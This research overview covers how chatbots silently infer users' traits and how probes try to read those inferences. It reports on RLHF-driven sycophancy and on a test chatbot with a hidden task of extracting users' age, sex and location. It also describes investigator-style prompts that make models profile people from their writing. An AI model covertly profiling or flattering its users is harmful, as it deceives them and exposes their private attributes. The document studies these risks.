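# Detecting What Language Models Silently Infer About Their Users

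## What a silent inference about a user is

Chatbots built on large language models fit their answers to the person they are talking to, partly on the strength of things that person never told them. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model answers with the rate for the euro. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give this example in their work for the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. The model has apparently concluded that the user is French, although nobody asked it to, and the answer gives no sign that it did. A guess that nobody requested and that the model does not state is a silent inference. The set of guesses about the user that a model holds during a conversation is its user model, which is part of the network's internal state and not a separate piece of software.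 ("Guess" is a convenience here and implies nothing about awareness.)

This example involves four things that are easy to confuse. The first is the fact about the user, who may be French or may be a Canadian just back from a week in Paris. The second is the model's guess, which may be wrong or half-formed. The third is what the model says when asked directly ("What nationality do you think I am?"), which might be "French" or a refusal to speculate. The fourth is what its answers presuppose. A rate in euros, for example, presupposes a user who spends euros, whatever their nationality. Choi and colleagues use the term "revealed belief" for the attribute that the model's answers presuppose, and they recover it by asking indirect questions, such as where to renew a driving licence.

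Studies of user models try to detect what a model guesses about its user, whether or not the guess is true. If a model is treating a woman as a man, a method that reports "male" has read the model correctly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. Nobody can observe the guess directly, and researchers disagree about what to measure instead. Choi and colleagues use the revealed belief, while Holmov and colleagues use a form of direct asking, in which they give the model multiple-choice questions about the user and treat the probabilities it assigns to the options as its beliefs. The two measures may well agree on a user's nationality, but they may not agree on wealth or bad intentions, which a chatbot may have learned not to discuss, so results from the two kinds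 of study are not interchangeable.

An answer can also assume something about a user who has given no cue. Choi and colleagues found that a model may assume the United States by default when a question depends on the country, so a reply in dollars to such a user is weak evidence of an inference. The Eiffel Tower case is better evidence because the model also answers "Paris" when asked for "the capital", and because mentioning Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead makes the model answer for Japan.

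### Where the idea came from

The idea that a chatbot contains a model of its user goes back to Viégas and Wattenberg's *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), a speculative essay on what an instrument panel for AI should display. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, and Viégas and Wattenberg noticed that ChatGPT's choice followed a pattern. In one conversation it used masculine forms, even while helping the user choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress.

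Viégas and Wattenberg conceded that this proves little. A giant table of which words tend to follow which would produce the same result without representing the user, because "dress" makes feminine endings more likely. The Eiffel Tower example is open to the same objection, since "Eiffel" and "euro" often appear together in ordinary text. Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that ChatGPT does represent the user's gender, with a feature that flipped from male to female at the word "dress", and that the feature is also there in English, where the grammar doesn't reveal it. They suggested that English speakers could expose it by giving ChatGPT their name and asking for a third-person description of themselves, which forces a choice of pronoun. They acknowledged that they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

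Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, gave the behaviour its usual name and a formal definition. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, so the fitting answer is brown; for "colour" it is black and white. They draw this as a causal graph. The text of the question determines its meaning and, separately, the model's estimate of the user's background *B*, and the two together determine the response *Y*. Implicit personalization exists if, for some pair of backgrounds,

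P(*Y* | do(*B* = b₀)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = b₁)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the background by intervention and does not merely observe it. Jin and colleagues could not do this. Finding *B* inside a language model and changing it was, they wrote, "beyond the limits of current interpretability research". They changed the cue instead: rewrite a question in the style of another background, keep its meaning, collect both answers, and test over many pairs whether the answers differ by more than chance allows. This shows that the cue matters. That a guess about the user carries the effect from cue to answer is an assumption built into the graph.

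A silent inference is a model's guess about a user, whether or not the model ever uses it. Implicit personalization covers both the guess and the tailoring that follows from it. The term doesn't imply that the tailoring is good or bad. Jin and colleagues count adapting to British or American usage as good for the user, and adapting educational help to a user's social class as bad.

### Why models form such guesses

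Training rewards a language model for profiling its users, so developers do not have to program it to do so. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, and it predicts better if it can infer what sort of author wrote each one.

Andreas (2022) showed this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with a made-up encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, every one by a single unnamed author, and trained a small network to predict them. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy, though the training data never mentioned authors. When Andreas set the starting state to the average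 for one of the two single-set types, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. He also describes an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which one unit of a network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. Forcing that unit up or down changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

Real text is much messier than this, as Andreas says. His account also concerns models that continue an author's text, whereas a chatbot replies to its user. Extending the account to users seems a small step, because which replies are likely depends on who is asking.

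The other pressure comes from human ratings. After the first stage of training, developers commonly have people compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model that predicts which one people prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Choi and colleagues argue that this leads naturally to user models, because answers that fit the rater score higher. Such an answer may be more helpful, as when a beginner gets a beginner's explanation, or it may merely tell people what they already think. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training and found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose.

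Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into behaviour. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it does not, let *r* be the reward, and let β be the strength of the training. For small β, the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β · Cov(*A*, *r*),

with the covariance taken over the responses that the model would have given before this training. In words, if the agreeing answers already in its repertoire earn more on average than the correcting ones, training produces more agreement. Their definition of a stance includes views that the user only implies, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" To agree with that question a model has to register a view that the user has not asserted, and at that point a reward for agreement becomes a reward for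 inference.

Recent evidence makes it less clear how much raters favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three collections of human preferences. They compared the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response with the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but not always. It reached 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

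These figures are evidence against the idea that ratings always teach flattery. They are weaker evidence against the idea that ratings teach user modelling, since a rater who rewards an answer pitched at her level also rewards the inference behind it. But neither Shapira and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked inside a model for guesses about its users, so this half of the explanation rests on argument and circumstantial evidence.

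### What a guess could look like inside the network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses this list and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the list. By the time the model reaches the question about the dollar, the numbers for the latest token can include information from "Eiffel". Researchers call the numbers that the network computes activations, and they call the running list the residual stream. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023, the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers for each token.

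Those 5,120 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one per coordinate. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results measures how far the point lies along the direction. If conversations with apparently French users land further along some direction than other conversations do, that direction is a candidate for the model's representation of "French user". A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such weights from labelled examples. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running to see whether its answers change.

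Chen, Wu and colleagues tried direct intervention on Llama-2-Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), only weeks after Jin and colleagues had described it as out of reach. They trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, steered the model along the directions they found, and showed users the readings on a live display. Viégas and Wattenberg were coauthors, and the display was a working version of the panel they had imagined. *What Kind of User Are You?*, also by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports such directions in several chatbots with public weights. When Viégas and Wattenberg revised their essay as *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they could cite the 2024 experiments as a sign that their proposal was feasible. They also noted that advertising and music services explain their profiling through features that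 people designed, whereas a chatbot's user model is a by-product of training that somebody has to find.

### What the term leaves out

Many chatbots now have a memory feature that stores facts from past conversations. A stored fact may contribute to a silent inference, but it is not itself an inference, and it raises different questions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps, which it calls hops. The first extracts what the user said, and memory features store the result. The second draws conclusions that the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has said nothing about her position at work, her relationship with her manager or the nature of her illness, yet a model can plausibly guess all three.

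Recalling a user from training data is also different from inferring something about them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the names and email addresses of well-known people. Given a name and a professional background, Claude could recall specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users, which is recognition rather than deduction from cues. Claude also used the identities without saying so, but the researchers had supplied them, so this was not a silent inference. It reported slightly less confidence in its own decisions when the user was a prominent AI figure, while its visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of trials.

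Research on personalization also distinguishes what someone states from what cues imply. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, separate audits that give the model a demographic persona from audits that vary only the cues. *Tailored to You* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, concerns stated information. Its system prompts instructed the model to use the details provided and not to speculate further, so its results don't show how inferred attributes affect users.

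Finally, an operator can ask a model for a profile of the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to go through a conversation, list as many personal attributes of the user as it can, and give a reason and a confidence score for each. The output shows what the model can infer on request, but not whether it makes the same guesses unasked while helping with the sick-leave email.

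### Two tests for a readout

A readout is any method's report of what the model has inferred about the user, whether the method is a probe, a second model or plain questioning. The readout reports an attribute *Â*(*h*), where *h* is the activations that a conversation produces. Choi and colleagues test a readout for consistency and control. Consistency is how often *Â*(*h*) matches the revealed belief, which is what the model's later answers presuppose. To test control, the experimenter edits the activations until the readout changes to a new value, then checks whether the answers change to match. For example, if the edit changes the readout from "female" to "male", advice on what to wear to a formal event should change from women's clothes to men's.

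Consistency alone is not enough, because activations carry traces of everything in the conversation. A probe could pick up the word "Eiffel", output "French" and correctly predict an answer in euros, even if the model chose euros for some other reason. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that cues in the wording largely explain the accuracies Chen and colleagues published for their probes.

Holmov and colleagues show that probes can read a model's beliefs about a user from activations that give little control over its answers. They compressed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, into a summary of 128 numbers, trained to carry the model's beliefs about the user. Probes read those beliefs about equally well from the summary and from the raw activations. But steering through the summary flipped the model's multiple-choice answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21%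 through the raw activations and 13% with a random vector of the same size. Steering one attribute through the summary also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so a test of control has to check whether other answers changed too.

Passing both tests does not identify a single true representation of the user. Choi and colleagues doubt that such a representation is even well defined, and settle for a readout that keeps predicting the model's behaviour when they alter its activations.

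## How much models can infer when they are asked to guess

The simplest way to find out what a language model can infer about a person is to give it some of that person's writing and ask. This measures what the model can infer when asked, which may be far more than it infers during an ordinary task such as converting a currency.

Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test of this kind in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They took 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016, and had nine models guess each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints a prompt adapted from theirs, which casts the model as an expert investigator, proposes "a guessing game", and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed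 by three guesses. GPT-4 did best in the test, getting 85.5% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). It got 86.2% of locations right, even though it had no list of places to choose from.

The 85.5% figure is GPT-4's rate of agreement with human guesses, because the Reddit users had not supplied the facts themselves. Members of the research team read each profile, wrote down the attributes they could infer, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly sure of. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from, such as one called Houston, and could search the web in harder cases. GPT-4 made its guesses at roughly a hundredth of the cost. People and the model may share a stereotype and agree on a wrong answer, but a second test is evidence against that explanation,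 at least for gender. On a set of 1,900 Twitter accounts with the author's gender on record, GPT-4 got 90.2% right.

Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot whose public task was to be good company and whose hidden task was to find out the user's age, sex and where they lived. Testing it on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also played the users, with 20 invented profiles and an instruction not to reveal the private details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. This shows that the technique can work, but it is a poor estimate of how well it would work on people, because GPT-4's messages as a user may include the kinds of hints that GPT-4 detects.

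### Checking the guesses against what people report

Dating profiles, unlike Reddit posts, come with a form on which the writers have answered set questions about themselves. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post from the MATS research programme of winter 2023–24, used essays that people wrote for the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words by each person and asked a plain question, such as whether the author was male or female. The baseline in this table uses only how common each answer is.

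| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

The gender result did not depend on words that indicated the author's gender, since dropping every profile that contained one lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. The model did much worse than the baseline on sexuality, because one answer is so common that looking for signs of the others adds more errors than it removes.

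The researchers also scored the probabilities behind the answers. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, the Brier score is

Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²,

averaged over profiles. A fifty-fifty guess between two labels scores 0.5, and a wrong answer given with complete certainty scores 2. On age GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 against 0.50 for the baseline, so it was right more often than the baseline and still had the worse score. It was too sure of itself when it was wrong. Rescaling its probabilities brought the score down to 0.31 and left the accuracy almost unchanged. A chatbot that acts on such guesses would therefore do some of its tailoring with a confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

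Essays on a dating site are at least partly about their author, whereas people mostly go to a chatbot to get something done. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves ("as a mother", "I am 25") and had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model well behind the current leaders, guess from the remainder. They report F1 scores. For one category,

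F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's guesses of that category that were correct and *R* is the share of people in the category whom it found. Averaged over categories by size, the score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For the typical user whose country or gender the model got right, the first 5% of the history was enough to settle the guess.

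The age result is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary classifier using simple text features reached 0.48. Accuracy also differed between groups, which the averages don't show. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four, it named the United States or Britain 91% of the time. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found that they cited technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. These explanations may not be the real causes of the guesses, but the errors are consistent with them.

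### One conversation about mental health

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can infer from a single conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 people, based on profiles from a US national health survey, each in a chat with GPT-5.4. Its instructions were to treat the person's details as private and not to volunteer them. The conversations were short, averaging about 12 user messages. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without the profile and made up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes.

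In the most revealing conversation, it recovered 15 of the 21 attributes when allowed three guesses for each, and 11 when only first guesses counted. Together, the 15 describe a 43-year-old married woman with a child and a master's degree, who treats patients in a hospital, has an anxiety disorder and depression, and had counselling in the past year but has none now. On average, it recovered 8.5 attributes per conversation with three guesses and 6.9 with one.

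The average combines attributes that differ widely in how often the model guessed them and how easy they were to guess. GPT-5.4 inferred a mental health condition in 234 of the 240 conversations and was right 95% of the time, which is less surprising given that users started these conversations because they felt low. It guessed the user's sex in only 61 conversations (always correctly), income in eight and region in one. Some of the recovered attributes were not inferences, since users who mention their age or marriage tend to state it outright. Others are easy to get right by default. The model was correct about sexual orientation in 93% of the 43 conversations where it guessed, which matches the baseline's accuracy on the dating profiles. The survey's distress scale has only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one.

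Wang and colleagues compared their simulated transcripts with real counselling sessions. GPT-5.4 found evidence about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the attributes differed. It found evidence of the client's sex in 86% of the real sessions and 25% of the simulated ones, and evidence of the severity of their depression in 27% of the real sessions and 86% of the simulated ones. The simulation probably exaggerates how much a model learns about a user's health and understates how much it learns about who the user is. Nobody has profiles of the real clients, so the accuracy of the guesses about them is unknown.

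### Personality is harder

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) predicted Reddit users' traits without a chatbot. They converted more than a million comments into lists of numbers with a small off-the-shelf text encoder, then trained logistic regressions and decision trees to predict what the commenters had said about themselves elsewhere on the site. They measured the gain in F1 over always guessing the most common answer. The average gain was about 0.25 for being female and for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the four traits of the Myers-Briggs personality test, such as introversion. These averages overstate the method's performance because a preliminary search had already picked out promising combinations of forum and trait. Some comments also contained plain statements such as "I'm a single male". The ranking of traits is still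 informative, and the success of such simple tools is one more reason to suspect that a probe may be detecting only the wording.

Other studies of personality have found similar results. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained classifiers on the ChatGPT logs of 668 people who had also taken a personality test. The classifiers sorted users into three levels on each trait and beat chance in several cases but not all. Their best accuracy was 61%, according to a news report by Desmarais (2026), *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, asked general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, to predict the questionnaire answers of people in 555 recorded interviews, and concluded that the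 models' ability was limited. Stronger models have come out since then. The task may also be hard partly because a personality score is only a rough summary of someone's questionnaire answers.

### From a photograph to a street

Users also send chatbots photographs, and models can often infer where they were taken. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly named the place. Gemini-3-Flash, following a structured procedure with web search, placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. Its median error was 9 kilometres, but occasional guesses on the wrong continent raised the mean to 521 kilometres. The model used climate and vegetation to identify the region, and smaller details, especially various kinds of signs, to find the street.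 Signs figured in its reasoning for 69% of the photographs it placed within a kilometre.

How the researchers asked made a large difference to how accurately GPT-5-mini located the same photographs. When they simply asked where a photograph was taken, its guess was within a kilometre 7.6% of the time. With web search, that rose to 11.1%. When they had it list the visual clues first and then narrow the location down from country to street, the figure reached 17.0%.

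Enough attributes can identify one person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that extracts identifying details from pseudonymous writing, searches for candidates and has a model check the best matches. In its best result, the system matched 68% of users to their other account, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

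### The cues in one message

An invented message shows how little a user has to say:

> Could you suggest a dinner for Thursday? My thesis meeting runs late, and I always get stuck waiting to do a hook turn on the way home. Any cheese has to be pasteurised, and no wine this time. Mum's coming, so we'll hear again how she watched the moon landing at primary school.

| Words | Likely guess | Another reading |
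|---|---|---|
| "thesis meeting" | A postgraduate student | A lecturer who supervises one |
| "hook turn" | Lives in Melbourne | Lives elsewhere and has met the same traffic rule |
| "Mum", "pasteurised" (the spelling) | Not American | An American who has moved |
| "pasteurised" (the meaning), "no wine this time" | Pregnant, and so a woman | One of the guests is pregnant |
| "moon landing at primary school" | Mother in her sixties, so the user is perhaps 25 to 45 | A stepmother, or an unusually young or old parent |

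The hook turn comes from Staab and colleagues, in whose example GPT-4 infers from that manoeuvre alone that a commuter is in Melbourne. In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), mentions of pasteurised food and alcohol-free drinks were among the phrases that revealed a pregnancy. "Mum" also makes Melbourne likelier, and the guess about the user's sex depends entirely on the guess about pregnancy, because nothing else in the message reveals it. If the user is a man cooking for his pregnant sister, the guesses about his sex and his health are both wrong because of the same mistake.

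Deleting names and places would change little in this message. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial anonymizer, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, where there was usually no name or number to delete.

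Huang and colleagues had AI assistants answer routine requests, such as a hotel booking, on behalf of users whose stored records pointed to a sensitive fact. A second model then guessed the fact from the reply. Because some guesses would be right without any cue, the researchers repeated the test with the sensitive records removed and subtracted the correct guesses that still occurred. When instructed to protect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the fact. But after the subtraction, the second model's first guess was still right for at least one of five replies in 21% of cases. The clues were requests the assistant had made, such as for a low-salt meal or a fridge for medicine.

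### What an answer or a refusal shows

All these results come from models that were asked to guess. A prompt that casts the model as an investigator and has it reason about one attribute after another may produce a guess that the model would never have formed while suggesting a dinner. With the photographs, for example, the structured procedure more than doubled the share that GPT-5-mini placed within a kilometre. The high scores show that the cues are there and that models can use them, but not how often a chatbot draws the same conclusions unasked. Most of these tests also have the model judge a stranger's text, and *Language Models Model Us* suggests that training a model to chat may teach it to treat its own user differently from other authors.

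In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) came closer to the ordinary situation by having 15 Japanese ChatGPT users ask GPT-5.2 to profile them from their own past conversations. The users asked it to separate what they had said from what it inferred, and to write "Not applicable" where it could not tell. They gave about 72% of the inferences one of the top two marks on a six-point scale of correctness, but the sample is small, and people easily agree with general descriptions of their own personality. The "Thinking" version of the model left the inference blank for place of origin in seven of 15 cases and for gender in six, but never for personality or values. When it did infer a gender or place of origin, users gave the inference high marks more than three-quarters of the time.

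In the other studies, gender is among the easiest attributes to infer and personality among the hardest, so the pattern of blanks doesn't match the difficulty of the task. The model may instead leave blank what it has learned is impolite to say. Agarwalla and Sayer point out that a chatbot's refusal to guess a user's age doesn't show what it has computed. Their experiment involved no chatbot, so it can't show that a chatbot computes age. GPT-5.2 could leave "gender" blank because it inferred no gender, or because it inferred one and didn't report it. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from the model's activations, or from its answers to questions that don't mention gender.

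## Linear probes, and whether they read the model or only the wording

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13B for the gender of the users in a set of conversations. The chatbot declined to guess in 88% of them, saying that it could not make assumptions. A linear probe on the same model's activations gave the right gender for 94%. This looks like evidence that the network contains a guess it doesn't report, which GPT-5.2's blanks could not provide. But according to an analysis published in October 2026, the probe may have picked up only traces of the wording, which could account for most of that 94%.

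### How to build a probe

Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 between an assistant and an invented user, averaging 7.5 turns. The prompts for gender specified a man or a woman and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Those for age, education and socioeconomic status included similar instructions, and some of the prompts allowed the user to state an age or a diploma outright.

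GPT-4 then classified the users from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned labels 93% of the time for gender, 95% for socioeconomic status and 88% for age. Most of the age errors were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. It could not determine education unless the user had stated it. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

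Next, they ran each conversation through Llama-2-Chat-13B and recorded the residual stream at a single token, which gives a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. The probe takes the weighted total of these numbers and converts it into a probability:

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · *x*)),

where θ is the list of weights. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative totals give probabilities near 1 or 0.

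A 2026 forum post, *What gives you away: how LLMs form opinions of you*, repeats the method on Llama-3.2-3B and gives example values. For a neutral message, the total for "male" is about 2.75, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.94. Adding "as a dad of three" raises the total to 5.5, or 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowers it to zero, or 0.5. Both phrases shift the total by about 2.75, but it starts so far toward "male" that "mum" only brings the probe to even odds.

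Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Chen and colleagues trained one probe for each category against the rest, so age has four (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), and they repeated this at every layer. For gender they had 5,120 weights and only 1,920 training conversations, so some setting of the weights would almost certainly fit the training labels perfectly even if the labels were random. The researchers therefore penalised large weights and measured accuracy on the fifth of the conversations they had held back.

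*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and describes a version that averages the weighted sum over every token in the text. Chen and colleagues instead read a single token, which differed between their two types of probe. For a reading probe, they started the chatbot's reply to the user's last message with an unfinished sentence ("I think the gender of this user is") and recorded the activations at its final token. For a control probe, they added nothing and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, where the network is about to answer an ordinary request.

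The best reading probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the four attributes, and the best control probes between 0.91 and 0.96. The reading probes are more accurate but weaker evidence of silent inference, because the unfinished sentence prompts the model to guess the attribute. A model that had not inferred the user's gender while planning a holiday might infer it only on reaching those words. The control probes better reflect what happens when a user just wants an answer.

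### Steering along the directions

To test whether the probes' directions affect the chatbot's answers, Chen and colleagues wrote, for each attribute, 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event (gender) or how supply and demand work (education). The chatbot answered each question twice, once steered towards each of two contrasting groups: female and male, older adult and adolescent, college and some schooling, or high and low socioeconomic status. In ten of the network's layers, the researchers added a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations at the latest token,

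*x* → *x* + *N*v,

where v is the direction and *N*, the strength, was 8 for the control probes. They repeated this for every token until the answer was complete. GPT-4 then had to pick which of the two answers was aimed more at, say, a female user. Guessing blindly would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Correct picks, control-probe direction | Correct picks, reading-probe direction |
|---|---|---|
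| Age | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Gender | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Education | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The control probes read all four attributes less accurately than the reading probes but steered the model better on each. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they learned from activations recorded during many kinds of request, while the reading probes learned from one artificial task. Their plots for older adults also suggest that steering along the reading direction pushes activations outside their normal range.

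Some of the steered answers differ mainly in tone. When the researchers set the user to "some schooling", the chatbot explained DNA as a special book of instructions. When they set the user to upper class, it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" and recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. As they increased the steering strength, it suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments.

Other answers differ in substance. A user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The unsteered chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. That is false, and a user would have no reason to connect it with a guess about their finances. Because the researchers imposed the guess, the example shows how such a guess can change an answer, but not how often a user who merely sounds poor would get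 the same one.

### A classifier that never sees the model

In the October 2026 analysis, *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg trained a classifier on only the text of the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. The classifier represents each conversation by counts of its words, word pairs and short runs of letters, with common items counting for less, and learns one weight per item. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which uses a similar baseline to check probes for unsafe prompts, notes that this is the same kind of classifier as a probe, but with word counts in place of activations. Garg's classifier contains no language model, so it treats "husband" and "wife" as no more related than "husband" and "bicycle".

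| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

Every reading probe scores within the text-only classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the classifier. The classifier did about as well when Garg removed the assistant's replies (0.91 to 0.98), so the revealing words are in the user's messages.

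Garg proposes reading any probe's score against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a deliberately simple description of the input, here the word counts, which makes it a wording floor. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

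A score of 1 means that the probe finds everything the input can reveal, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the word counts. Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1. For the reading probe on gender,

*U* = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg's published figure, computed before rounding, is 0.27.

The gap between the probe and the floor is too small and uncertain to show that a quarter of the probe's evidence survives. The gap is two points, or about ten of the 480 conversations on which Chen and colleagues tested gender. Moving the floor across its margin of error, from 0.89 to 0.94, takes *U* from 0.45 to zero. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because Chen and colleagues picked the best layer and reported its score on the same held-back conversations, whereas Garg chose the text classifier on one set of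 conversations and scored it on another. With so little headroom, Garg advises comparing the raw accuracies, which are practically the same.

Garg also trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, and Garg infers that the classifier partly learns the style of the model that wrote the conversations. This seems right for age and socioeconomic status, because a classifier trained and tested only on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. It fits gender less well, because that classifier reached only 0.77, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations may contain fewer obvious signs of gender. They would be a better test of the gender probes, which could beat the text classifier by up to 0.23 instead of 0.08, but Chen and colleagues pooled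 the two sources and reported a single accuracy.

### What a score at the floor means

Other probes easily outperform classifiers that see only the text. Garg applied the same method to published probes for whether a statement is true. A text classifier trained on sentences comparing two numbers and tested on sentences about Spanish words and their English translations scored 0.49, which is chance. With the same training and test sets, the published probes reached 0.97. The words that reveal the answer in one set don't help in the other, so the probes must have learned something more general. Probes for features of a conversation can also outperform text classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both a probe and a word-count classifier on invented conversations, and the classifier did significantly worse than the probe on other datasets.

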